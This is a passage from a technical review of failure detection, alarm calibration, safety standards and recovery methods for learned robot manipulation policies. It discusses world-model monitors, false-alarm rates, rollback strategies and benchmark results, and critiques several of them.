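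The calibration runs should be about as long as the runs in real use, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high score. Even a low false alarm rate per run can produce many alarms per day. If each run lasts 24 seconds, a robot completes 1,200 runs in an eight-hour shift, and a 5% false alarm rate interrupts about 60 of them.

A single threshold for the whole run can be insensitive during its quiet parts. If the score always rises when the gripper closes, the threshold has to be above that peak, and a smaller but unusual rise while the arm carries the mug goes unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold that changes with time,

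δₜ = μₜ + q̂ σₜ

where μₜ is the average score of successful runs at time t and σₜ measures how much their scores usually vary at that time. For each calibration run, they find the largest value of (score − μₜ) / σₜ, and q̂ is the (1 − α) quantile of these values. The limit still applies to the whole run. In their formulas, however, the same runs determine both μₜ and q̂, which makes the calibration runs look slightly more typical than a new run would. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) avoids this by estimating the average from one group of runs and the quantile from another. A time-varying threshold also needs runs that keep a similar pace, since a robot that grasps the mug two seconds late reaches its normal peak when the threshold is low.

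### Missed failures and new settings

Conformal calibration on successful runs limits the false alarm rate, but not how many failures the check misses. A check that gave every run a random score would still meet a 5% false alarm limit, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. The score has to separate successful runs from failed ones, and only tests on failed runs can show whether it does.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on failed runs as well. Its detector reads a VLA's internal features and doesn't predict a future scene, but the calibration method, Learn-then-Test, works with any score. The method looks for thresholds at which, with at least 90% probability, the false alarm rate is at most α and the detector catches at least a share β of failures by the time they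 happen. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none, which warns the engineer that the detector is not good enough for the requested rates.

The method was tested in 14 experiments with different divisions of the tasks. Depending on the targets, it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of them. In the others, both rates met their targets on new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of the experiments that produced a threshold, and the detection target in 57% to 90%.

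An ordinary conformal threshold met its false alarm target in 57% to 71% of the experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The theorem limits only the average false alarm rate across calibration sets, so some sets can exceed the target even on familiar tasks. The guarantee does not apply to the unfamiliar tasks, because those runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. A new gripper, a worn joint or different lighting could also break exchangeability.

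### A monitor for a two-armed robot

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, calibrated a world model's scores for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, so the failures, mostly dropped cables, were the technician's rather than a learned policy's.

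The world model takes recent images from the gripper cameras, the robot's state and its commands, and predicts a probability distribution over the next latent. It trains only on successful runs. Because it works with latents from a pretrained video encoder, it has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. Ward and colleagues tested two scores. The first is the model's uncertainty, the average standard deviation of the predicted distribution. The second is the prediction error, the difference between the predicted latent and the one encoded from the next camera images. They smoothed each score over 50 steps and took its highest value in the run.

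They set the thresholds for a 15% false alarm rate using seven successful runs, then tested them on seven other successful runs and nine failed ones. The table gives averages over 32 random divisions of the successful runs:

| Score | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Unfamiliarity score from FAIL-Detect | 86.8% | 91.3% |
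| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Random numbers | 55.3% | 25.7% |

Seven calibration runs cannot support a limit below 12.5%, so 15% is close to the strictest level available. The test is also too small to rank the top three scores. Each successful run counts for 14 percentage points, and the difference between 95.1% and 91.3% is less than half of what one failed run counts for.

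With correct calibration, the check should have accepted about 85% of successful runs even with random scores, but it accepted only 55.3%. A change of setting cannot explain the gap, because random scores do not depend on the setting, so the calibration procedure probably missed its target rate in this test. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the measured rates did not always match the target and suspect that there were too few runs.

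In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, as a useful alarm requires. It also tended to rise when the operator abandoned a grasp, because abandoned grasps were rare in the training data, even though they were not failures. The uncertainty returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view. A check that used only the latest score would then have missed the accident, but the run's highest score still reflected it.

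### A monitor for an inspection robot

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) extended this design to distinguish known failures from unfamiliar situations, or anomalies. Their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, points a movable camera at pressure gauges and similar instruments. A known failure is a view that could produce a wrong reading, for instance because a pipe hides part of the needle. An anomaly is something like glare or blur that prevents any reading.

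One system uses two world models, one trained on videos of successes and the other on videos of known failures, with only 14 training videos for each. The success model's error threshold was calibrated on 45 successes, and the failure model's on 37 failures. If only the success model's error is below its threshold, the system labels the video a success. If only the failure model's error is below its threshold, it labels the video a known failure. If both errors are above their thresholds, it labels the video an anomaly.

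The table shows the share of test videos that received the correct label when the score was the error in the predicted latent:

| Threshold quantile | Successes (45) | Known failures (37) | Anomalies (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95% | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| 100% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Higher thresholds made the results worse for all three groups, even the successes, which should benefit from a higher threshold when a check uses only one. A high threshold lets both models accept the same video, and the rule has no label for that case. Ho and colleagues preferred the 90% quantile after seeing these test results, so accuracy on new videos may be somewhat lower.

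When the threshold is calibrated on failures, the system can call a known failure a success only if the failure model rejects it. With a correctly calibrated 10% threshold, the model rejects at most 10% of new failures that resemble the calibration failures. Ho and colleagues do not claim this guarantee because they cannot assume exchangeability, and it would not cover unfamiliar failures anyway.

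On average, the labels came one to three seconds before a human observer could tell the outcome. On the real robot, however, each classification took about three minutes, which is acceptable for reading a gauge but too slow for controlling an arm. The delay was mainly due to running the models on a remote computer.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms if hazards are rare, as the earlier example with 10,000 actions showed. In its main accuracy test, Safe-Guard caught 92.5% of hazards and wrongly flagged 8.1% of safe chunks. About nine alarms in ten were correct because nearly half of the test chunks were hazardous. With the same error rates, about nine alarms in ten would be false if only 1 chunk in 100 were hazardous.

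Podolinsky and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. If π is the share of hazardous cases, the probability that an alarm is correct is

P(hazard | alarm) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR is the hit rate and FPR is the false alarm rate. With Safe-Guard's rates, the formula gives:

| Share of chunks that are hazardous | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 45%, as in the accuracy test | 90% |
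| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

Catching more hazards would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. If Safe-Guard caught every hazard, the 10% in the third row would rise to only 11%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 8.1% to about 0.9%.

Podolinsky and colleagues report that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms are correct, depending on the targets. Their loosest target allows false alarms in half of all successful runs. At that rate, 58% of alarms can be correct only if at least 41% of runs fail. If a robot rarely fails, a much smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

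In 400 simulated trials with an earlier version of Safe-Guard, Shan and colleagues found that 1.8% of the chunks the policy proposed were hazardous and that only about one rejection in five was correct. This is better than the 10% in the table because hazards were more common and the false alarm rate was only 5.3%. The check was still useful, since only 0.35% of accepted chunks were hazardous.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much time each one takes. At one chunk per second, an hour of movement contains 3,600 chunks. If 1% of them are hazardous, Safe-Guard would raise about 290 false alarms. If each causes an automatic retreat of 1.4 seconds, the total delay is just under seven minutes. If a person has to spend 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all takes almost two and a half hours.

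Shan and colleagues also varied the threshold over 160 simulated trials, which shows the exchange between safety and time:

| Threshold | Chunks rejected | Trials with a hazard | Retreat time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 s |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 prevented seven hazardous trials and added about 18 seconds of retreating for each one prevented. Lowering it from 0.40 to 0.30 prevented four more and added about 56 seconds for each. Both delays are acceptable to keep a blade away from a hand, but the second may be too long to prevent a light touch against a box, and a single threshold for all hazards cannot reflect this difference.

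False alarms can also reduce an operator's trust. An operator who has checked nine harmless alarms may dismiss the next one without looking, or switch the check off to finish the work. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, addresses a similar risk in a clause on minimising the motivation to defeat safety functions (ISO, 2023).

### Certified safety functions on industrial robots

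Industrial robots have separate safety functions that do not depend on a learned score. The main standard for the robots themselves is ISO 10218-1, whose current text (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. It also sets general requirements for safety functions, covering performance, fault detection, settings and communications. It calls for verification and validation, and a binding annex covers measuring stopping time and distance.

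The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 clarifies the functional safety requirements and divides robots into two classes for applying them. It adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety and includes requirements for robots that work close to people. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, it does not cover service robots or consumer products, so a household robot putting away mugs is outside its scope.

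ISO 13849-1 deals with how reliably a control system performs a safety function. ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023* gives the example of a rotor that must stop when someone opens its guard. The standard covers the whole chain from the safety-related input, such as the guard switch, to the output that stops the rotor. ISO defines the standard's five performance levels by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

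The designer first determines the level each function requires. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, an annex to ISO 13849-1 gives a method for doing this if the standard for the particular machine does not specify a level. The designer then has to show that the system reaches the required level, taking into account component reliability, the share of faults the system detects, and faults that could disable several parts at once. The standard also covers response time and software, and calls for validation by analysis and testing.

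A learned check does not fit easily into this scheme, because it can miss a hazard while every component works as designed. In the example with 1% hazardous chunks, Safe-Guard would miss between two and three hazards per hour of movement even with no faults. Its miss rate also depends on the objects and tasks involved, so a figure from one workplace may not hold in another. Conformal calibration does not solve this, because it limits false alarms rather than dangerous failures. Shan and colleagues state that Safe-Guard gives no safety guarantee.

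A learned check should be added on top of the certified functions. It can request a stop or a retreat, but it should not be able to cancel a protective stop or raise a speed limit. If it fails to detect a person's hand, the certified functions still work as they would without it. The learned check can add protection against events the certified functions do not detect, such as a cup about to tip off the edge of a table.

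## Rollback and recovery after an alarm

After an alarm interrupts a movement, the robot still has to reach a state from which it can finish the task, or hold still and wait for help. The usual first step is rollback, which returns the arm to an earlier pose but doesn't return the objects it has moved. The motors control the arm's pose directly, but to put an object back, the robot has to handle it again, which is the kind of action that has just gone wrong.

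### How much the robot can repair

If the robot misses its grasp and the mug hasn't moved, raising the arm restores the earlier state. If the fingers have pushed the mug aside or tipped it over, the robot needs a different grasp or has to set the mug upright first. The robot can't undo a broken mug or a spill. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that tips over a cup of marbles while trying to grasp it. The marbles scatter, and the robot can no longer finish the task.

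Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, measured how well current policies cope with the first two kinds of failure. They let six policies work on simulated LIBERO tasks, saved the state of the simulator after real failures, and sorted 2,178 of these states into four levels. They then started policies from the saved states. The last column averages the results of six policies over four groups of tasks:

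| Level | What the robot has to do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action, because the scene has hardly changed | 33% |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has moved a little | 22% |
| 3 | Restore the object first, for example by setting it upright | 14% |
| 4 | Clear away or restore something else that now blocks the task | 3% |

Seven of the sixteen figures for one policy exactly match those for another, which suggests a copying error, but the decline remains without either policy. A vision-language model assigned the levels, and people checked them. The benchmark contains only failures after which the robot can still complete the task, so it has no spills or breakages.

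Even level 1 is hard for these policies, because they often carry on as if the last action had worked. In one run, the robot missed a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate. In a level 4 case, the robot kept reaching for a wine bottle behind a bowl and pushed the bowl into a worse position.

### Retracing the last few seconds

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, built the simplest kind of recovery. Their system, Backtrack, predicts no future scene. Like SAFE, it estimates the probability of failure from the policy's internal features. The controller then works as follows:

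1. At every step of normal operation, it records how the arm moved and what the gripper was told to do.
2. When the failure probability exceeds a threshold, between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the policy, it pauses the policy.
3. It plays the recorded movements backwards, either for 50 steps (about 2.5 seconds) or until the probability has fallen far enough.
4. It hands control back to the policy, which plans from a new image. The alarm stays off for the next 50 steps.

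The controller records the arm's actual movement, which can differ from the movement the policy commanded. If the table stops the gripper on its way down, reversing the full command would raise the gripper further than it had descended.

On LIBERO-Long, the group of tasks with the most steps, each policy ran 2,500 times with Backtrack and 2,500 times without:

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
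|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Both versions had the same time limit, twice the usual one, and retreats counted against it. Doubling the limit without Backtrack added only 2.3 to 3.7 points, so longer runs alone do not explain the gains. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of their five random seeds. On the other two seeds, the gains were 7.2 points for SmolVLA, 0.7 for π0.5 and 7.4 for π0-FAST, so the benefit for π0.5 may be smaller than the table suggests. Landeg and Tambe did not include a control with retreats at random times, and they ran all the experiments in simulation.

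On the three groups of shorter tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1. Landeg and Tambe explain the risk with a simple formula. If S and F are the shares of runs that succeed and fail without recovery, and recovery rescues a share c of the failures but spoils a share b of the successes, then

change in success rate = cF − bS

On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time. Spoiling 1% of those successes would lower the success rate by 0.99 points, while rescuing every failure would raise it by only 0.8. A reliable policy therefore needs a recovery method that rarely interferes. On LIBERO-Long, a lower threshold combined with retreats of up to 150 steps reduced π0.5's success rate from 94.7% to 92.8%.

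Another experiment, on the MetaWorld benchmark, compared two ways of returning the arm to an earlier pose. Driving it back along its path raised success by 2.8 points, while placing it there instantly, which is possible only in simulation, raised success by 5.7 points. The instant return is more precise, takes no time and cannot hit anything on the way, but the experiment did not measure how much each advantage contributed.

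### Returning to a chosen checkpoint

A retreat of fixed length may end at a point where the failure was already under way. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses checkpoints to return to in advance. A vision-language model marks moments in the training demonstrations that would make good restarting points, such as the end of a grasp or the start of a new subtask. For each checkpoint, the system stores the policy's internal features from one typical demonstration.

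While the robot works, the system compares its current features with every stored checkpoint. Once the similarity to a checkpoint has stopped rising for 30 steps (one second), the robot has evidently passed it, and the system stores the arm's pose at the closest match. After an alarm, the arm moves straight to that pose, and the system deletes the old plan and restarts the policy. If someone has reopened a drawer that the robot had closed, the scene resembles an earlier checkpoint again, and the system can select that checkpoint.

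The alarm comes from the policy's consistency with itself, again without a predicted scene. At each step, the policy outputs a new chunk that overlaps with the plan from the step before. The divergence score is

D = mean of (planned action − newly planned action)²

over the actions that both plans cover. A sharp rise means that the policy has suddenly changed its plan. Across six tasks on a real two-armed robot, this alarm had an average balanced accuracy of 95%, compared with 78% for FAIL-Detect. Its threshold is the 99.9% quantile of the scores from all frames of ten successful runs, so it sets no limit on false alarms per run.

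A self-consistency check can miss failures because a policy can stick to a bad plan. *RESETTLE* (2026), which also triggers on disagreement between actions, shows seven failed runs in which no alarm went off. In one, the robot knocked a bowl out of position while putting cream cheese into it.

Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues varied the alarm and the recovery separately, with 20 runs per task. In the disturbed runs, an operator nudged objects or reopened drawers until part of the task had visibly failed.

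| Alarm and recovery | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Self-consistency, rewind until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| FAIL-Detect, return to a checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Self-consistency, return to a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Where the robot rewound to mattered far more than the alarm. Rewinding until the score looked normal was hardly better than doing nothing, because the arm stopped on the path that had led to the failure. The high success rate after disturbances also depends on the type of disturbance, since most required the robot only to repeat something it could already do, such as closing a drawer. Success after a disturbance was lowest for folding a towel, at 55%.

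The method returns the arm to a saved pose without checking that the scene still fits it. Suppose the checkpoint was saved just after the robot grasped a mug, which has since slipped out. The arm returns to that pose with an empty gripper, unless the loss shows up in the features and the system picks an earlier checkpoint. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues leave checking the scene before recovery to future work.

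### Steering towards a predicted scene

The next two methods use predicted images as targets for recovery. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, work with a VLA that, unlike most, predicts an image of its next subgoal and uses it to choose actions. After a failure, such a policy would normally predict a new subgoal from the disturbed scene, which may look unlike its training data. Their method, B2FF, prepares the subgoals before anything has gone wrong:

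1. Before the arm moves, the VLA predicts an image of the first subgoal, then uses that image to predict the second, and so on up to twelve.
2. If an alarm comes at chunk f, the system takes the images for chunks f − 1, f, f + 1, f + 2 and f + 4 as candidates. These correspond to going back, trying again or skipping ahead.
3. A selector network scores each candidate, given the current image and a few earlier ones.
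4. The VLA keeps the best-scoring image as its goal for the next five chunks and computes only the actions.

To train the selector, Shin and colleagues caused 400 failures in simulation and tried each candidate from each failed state, which took up to 2,000 attempts. The VLA needed no retraining.

B2FF was tested on LIBERO by shifting the gripper, moving an object a few centimetres or laying it on its side. The VLA alone succeeded in 56.3% of 480 runs. With B2FF, it succeeded in 74.0% when the system was given the exact time of the failure. When B2FF had to detect the failure from the arm's own movements, success was 64.4%, so imperfect timing removed more than half of the gain. Using real images from earlier in the run as goals gave 62.3%, even with the exact time. Those images can only lead back to states the robot has already visited.

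On a real arm, B2FF succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials with a shifted gripper or object. But it is slow, taking 190 seconds to prepare the images before each run and another 2.15 seconds for each set of recovery actions. Shin and colleagues exclude irreversible failures and cases where the needed object is missing or the VLA lacks the necessary skill.

### FAVOR: putting the lost condition into words

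FAVOR, the method in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, uses predicted images both to raise the alarm and to decide what to restore. Its world action model outputs 16 actions at a time and predicts a frame for every fourth action. Each frame serves as an anchor, showing the state the task should be in at that moment.

1. After every fourth action, a learned verifier compares the camera images with the matching anchor.
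2. If the verifier's score exceeds a threshold, the robot discards the rest of the chunk.
3. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters receives the anchor, the current image and the task, and writes one short command, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle".
4. The WAM follows this command for up to 64 actions.
5. The vision-language model compares the scene with the anchor again. Once it judges that the lost condition is back, or the allotted steps run out, the robot resumes the original task.

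The command describes the condition to restore and leaves out irrelevant details of the anchor, such as a spurious reflection that the WAM generated.

The verifier compares the two images patch by patch and also uses the executed actions and the anchor's position in the chunk. A recurrent network carries evidence from one anchor to the next. In the first stage of training, the simulator runs the same planned actions twice from one state, once unchanged and once with the later arm movements made noisy or rescaled. Each anchor's label records whether the altered run has departed from the clean one. In the second stage, the verifier learns from whole runs labeled only as successes or failures. For a failed run, training raises only the highest score, because much of the run may have gone well. For a successful run, it lowers both the highest score and the average.

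A further difficulty is that this WAM almost ignores its instructions. With the camera image fixed, an empty instruction produces nearly the same internal attention pattern as the real one. FAVOR therefore strengthens the command with classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the video network computes its output twice, as v(ℓ) with the command ℓ and as v(∅) with an empty instruction, and uses

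v = v(∅) + γ · (v(ℓ) − v(∅))

With γ = 1, this equals v(ℓ). FAVOR uses γ = 5, which makes the command's influence five times as large. If one component of the output is 2.0 without the command and 2.1 with it, the guided value is 2.5. In the paper's example with the command "pick up the cup", the predicted video did not reflect the command at γ = 1. At γ = 3, it showed the arm leaving its path without grasping anything, and at γ = 5 it showed a grasp.

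As a detector, the verifier is very good. The paper scored six methods on the same recorded LIBERO runs and calibrated each to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR's verifier | 0.992 | 0.781 | 97.1% |
| Pixel difference from the anchor | 0.956 | 0.472 | 67.6% |
| Distance between image features and the anchor's | 0.944 | 0.401 | 73.5% |
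| FAIL-Detect, adapted | 0.951 | 0.512 | 73.5% |
| SAFE, adapted, each image separately | 0.935 | 0.664 | 67.6% |
| SAFE, adapted, image sequence | 0.712 | 0.152 | 38.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 34 failed runs, of which the verifier flagged 33 and the best alternatives flagged 25. A difference of eight runs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The two adapted methods used general image features, so their scores may not reflect how well the original versions would perform.

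### Ten runs in four thousand

The improvement in task success is tiny by comparison. The paper tested different responses to the same alarms, with 4,000 runs on LIBERO and 1,698 on LIBERO-Plus:

| Response to an alarm | Success, LIBERO | Reduction in failures, LIBERO | Success, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm or recovery | 97.85% | none | 72.60% |
| Replan with the original instruction | 97.92% | 3.3% | 72.60% |
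| Corrective command without the anchor | 98.02% | 7.9% | 72.53% |
| FAVOR | 98.10% | 11.6% | 72.98% |

On LIBERO, FAVOR reduced the number of failures from 86 to 76. If the runs with and without FAVOR were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference this large, since the gain is 0.25 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.3. The evidence could be stronger if each run with FAVOR matched a run without it up to the alarm. It would then depend on how many runs FAVOR rescued from failure and how many it caused to fail. With ten rescued and none caused to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 experiments. With 20 rescued and ten caused to fail, it would occur about once in ten. The paper reports neither these counts nor confidence intervals. The gain on LIBERO-Plus, about six runs, is just as uncertain.

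The limited room for improvement on LIBERO does not explain why 76 failures remained. The verifier flags nearly all failed runs, yet the net reduction in failures was only about one in nine. Similarly, about 2,260 of 30,000 simulated runs with Backtrack failed, and only 29 of those raised no alarm. Recognising at some point that a run is failing is therefore no longer the main obstacle in these simulations.

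The alarm may still come too late for recovery. A failed run counts as flagged even if the score rises only at the end, and the FAVOR paper acknowledges that the score may become high only after the error is irreversible. In another case from *RESETTLE*, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, but recovery began only after the arm had moved on, and the robot never retrieved the bowl. The effect of exact timing on B2FF also suggests that late alarms can hinder recovery.

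The other obstacle is carrying out the repair. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had people steer simulated robots through 3,184 recoveries and added these to the training data of the GR00T N1.5 policy. Its success rate when starting from failed states rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. On the standard tasks, where the policy has to notice and correct its own mistakes, success rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

### Hazards of the recovery movement

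The studies of Backtrack, Rewind-IL, B2FF and FAVOR measure task success but do not count collisions or drops during recovery. None of the four systems predicts the outcome of the recovery movement to check it for hazards, even though the scene has just departed from the plan. A system with an action-conditioned world model could test the recovery movement before the arm moves, as it would any other candidate movement.

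The gripper's behavior during rollback matters most when the robot is holding something. On LIBERO, Backtrack repeats the gripper commands in reverse order, so if the robot has picked up a mug, the gripper opens when the arm passes the point where it grasped it. If the arm has returned accurately, the mug ends up roughly where it came from. But the return is only approximate, and an error in height could make the gripper drop the mug. Reversing past a release is also risky, because the gripper closes where the mug is now standing and may knock it over. Keeping the gripper closed throughout prevents the drop, but then the arm swings the mug back through the scene.

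A path that was clear on the way out may also be blocked on the way back. If the arm has knocked over a bottle behind it, retracing the path can push the bottle off the table. Landeg and Tambe warn that contact during the reversal may move displaced objects further. Rewind-IL's straight return has a different problem, because the arm may never have travelled that line before. Rewind-IL uses this return in a workspace without obstacles and suggests reverse replay or a motion planner for cluttered ones. Pan and colleagues add a small random disturbance to their rollback, which changes the next attempt slightly but does not make the path safer.

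Unnecessary retreats add to this exposure. π0-FAST retreated in 34% of its LIBERO-Long runs with Backtrack but failed in only 15% without it, so more than half of the runs with a retreat would probably have succeeded without retreating.

### Limiting retries and calling a person

Repeated attempts can make a scene steadily worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues saved the state of one failing run every 20 steps and restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy could complete the task from the two states saved before the failure, but not from any of the later ones.

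A limit on retries gives up little when retrying works and prevents most of the damage when it doesn't. Suppose each attempt to lift a mug has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of knocking the mug to the floor, and otherwise changes nothing. With unlimited attempts, the mug ends up on the floor 9% of the time, and a limit of three attempts only reduces this to 8%. Now suppose the policy has misjudged the mug's position, so that each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, while the risk of knocking it down is still 5%. The mug then ends up on the floor half the time with unlimited attempts, but only 14% of the time with three. Landeg and Tambe varied the limit from one to five retreats for π0.5 and found no clear difference in success, although their test could have missed a difference of a few points.

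Backtrack allows three retreats per run and FAVOR allows one intervention. After that, both switch off the alarm and let the policy continue unassisted. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where a failed run does no harm, but on a real robot it removes the check from runs that have already gone wrong. Rewind-IL sets no limit, although its successful runs needed only 1.26 recoveries on average. WAtcher stops the robot after three rejections in a row.

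Stopping is the safest response to most failures that a robot cannot repair, but engineers still have to define what the stopped robot does. If an arm freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing, and if the gripper opens when the arm stops, the robot drops whatever it is holding. A robot holding a mug in mid-air should keep its gripper closed until someone can take the mug or the robot can lower it onto a clear surface.

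In *ARMADA*, several robots share a group of human operators. When a robot's failure detector raises an alarm, the robot queues a request for help, and the system assigns the oldest request to an idle operator. Meanwhile, the arm rewinds to the last moment when its deviation score was at most a fifth of the current value, and a person has to put the objects back. The operator can then guide the robot through the difficult part, and the system adds the recording to the policy's training data. After two rounds of retraining on four real tasks, the share of human intervention had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method that needs constant supervision.

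*Recova* (2026) adds visual checks of whether the scene has been restored, and reports how often people intervene as well as how often the robot succeeds. The intervention rate matters because a robot that calls for help at every alarm could have a high success rate while saving little work. Yu and colleagues regard human resets as a temporary solution, but note that existing automatic methods can undo only simple, reversible actions, such as picking up an object and putting it down.

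## When the prediction is wrong

The effect of a wrong prediction depends on the direction of the error and on when the check runs. The table lists the possibilities for one planned movement:

| Predicted outcome | Real outcome | Check before the movement | Check during the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Lets the movement run | No alarm |
| Safe | Hazard | Misses the hazard | Can raise an alarm, perhaps too late |
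| Hazard | Safe | Stops the robot needlessly | Raises a false alarm if the movement runs |
| Hazard | Hazard | Prevents the accident | Finds no difference, so no alarm |

When the forecast is too optimistic, an execution-time check can catch the failure that a pre-execution check missed. If the forecast shows a mug standing on the shelf while the real mug is slipping, the camera images will soon show the slip. A needless stop leaves no such evidence, because the robot never runs the rejected movement. To count needless stops, researchers have to run the rejected movements anyway, as Zheng and colleagues did with ContactGuard, or replay them in a simulator.

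Shan and colleagues measured how much a wrong forecast affects their detector, Safe-Guard. When they replaced the imagined images with those from an unrelated test case, balanced accuracy fell by 10.9 points, from about 94% to 83%. Replacing the planned commands lowered it by 36.8 points. Safe-Guard also receives the current images and the commands, so it can still classify many movements correctly when the forecast is useless. ContactGuard's probe lacks this protection because it receives only the predicted latent.

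Safe-Guard would still make mistakes with perfect predictions, since its balanced accuracy was 93.6% even when it was given the real outcomes from the simulator. Part of the 6.4-point shortfall may come from facts that an image of the outcome doesn't show.

### Facts missing from both scenes

A check compares only what its images or latents represent. If the predicted and observed scenes leave out the same fact, they can match exactly while the robot does harm. A gripper squeezing a plate with 40 newtons can look the same as one squeezing with 4, and a hot pan can look like a cold one. If a box hides a glass from every camera, the glass may be missing from both the predicted image and the observed one, even as the arm pushes the box into the glass.

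A more accurate video model would not help in these cases. The robot needs a force sensor, a thermal sensor, another camera or a record of where the glass stood before the box hid it. Both the predictor and the check have to use that information.

A person about to enter the workspace is a harder case because the current images may not show them. The forecast can be right about everything on the table and still miss the person. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels a metre during a one-second chunk. Short forecasts reduce this risk but don't remove it, so certified stop functions remain necessary.

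### Predicted videos compared with real recordings

Other errors come from the predictor itself, and recordings of real robots can reveal them. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) tested seven world models on 335 recorded episodes. People controlled an AgiBot G2 robot in 100 episodes and a YAM robot in 75, and used their bare hands in 100. A learned policy controlled the AgiBot in the remaining 60. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers.

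Each human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, of which about 40% fail. A model receives only the first image and the full list of recorded actions, then generates a video of the whole episode. Comparing this video with the recording tests whether the model reproduces the consequences of those actions, including the mistakes.

Two of the benchmark's four scores matter most for a safety check. For the physical score, a vision-language model judges whether the generated image at the end of each attempt shows the real outcome, such as a cup held by the gripper. The position score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. The other two cover image quality around the interaction and the arm's position across several cameras. In a study with 119 participants, people preferred the better-scoring video in 88% to 93% of paired comparisons.

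In one example, the real gripper closes without picking up a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. A pre-execution check that used this video would approve the grasp. An execution-time check could use the same wrong prediction to detect the failure, because the empty gripper would clearly differ from the one holding fruit in the video.

The table gives the results for human-operated episodes on the AgiBot, where higher scores are better:

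| Model | Physical score, first 30 s | Physical score, full episode | Position score, first 30 s | Position score, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

The other two models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, were tested only on videos of human hands.

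A model that showed every attempt succeeding, but made no other mistake, would have a physical score of about 60. Over full episodes, the best model barely reached that level and the others were far below it. The physical score combines imagined successes with imagined failures, so these results do not show that the models always predict success, and they cannot be converted into separate rates of missed hazards and needless stops.

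### The arm is easier to predict than the object

The position score averages two scores, one for the arm and one for the objects. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored lower for the objects, on both robots and with human hands. In one generated video, the arm's path was close to the real one, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open.

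Unlike the arm's path, the object's movement depends heavily on grip, friction and weight, which the model has to infer from pictures. *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (2026) describes how recent models draw the commanded robot pose into the input images instead of using only numerical commands. This makes the predicted arm follow its commands much more reliably, but it improves predictions of the objects' movement much less. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted gripper opens to release a cup, but the cup then rises with the open gripper.

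That error is particularly bad for a safety check. If the arm lets go of a mug above the floor, such a model could predict that the mug stays in the air, and a detector for falling objects would miss the fall. The same weakness may help explain why Safe-Guard caught gradual slips less often than collisions.

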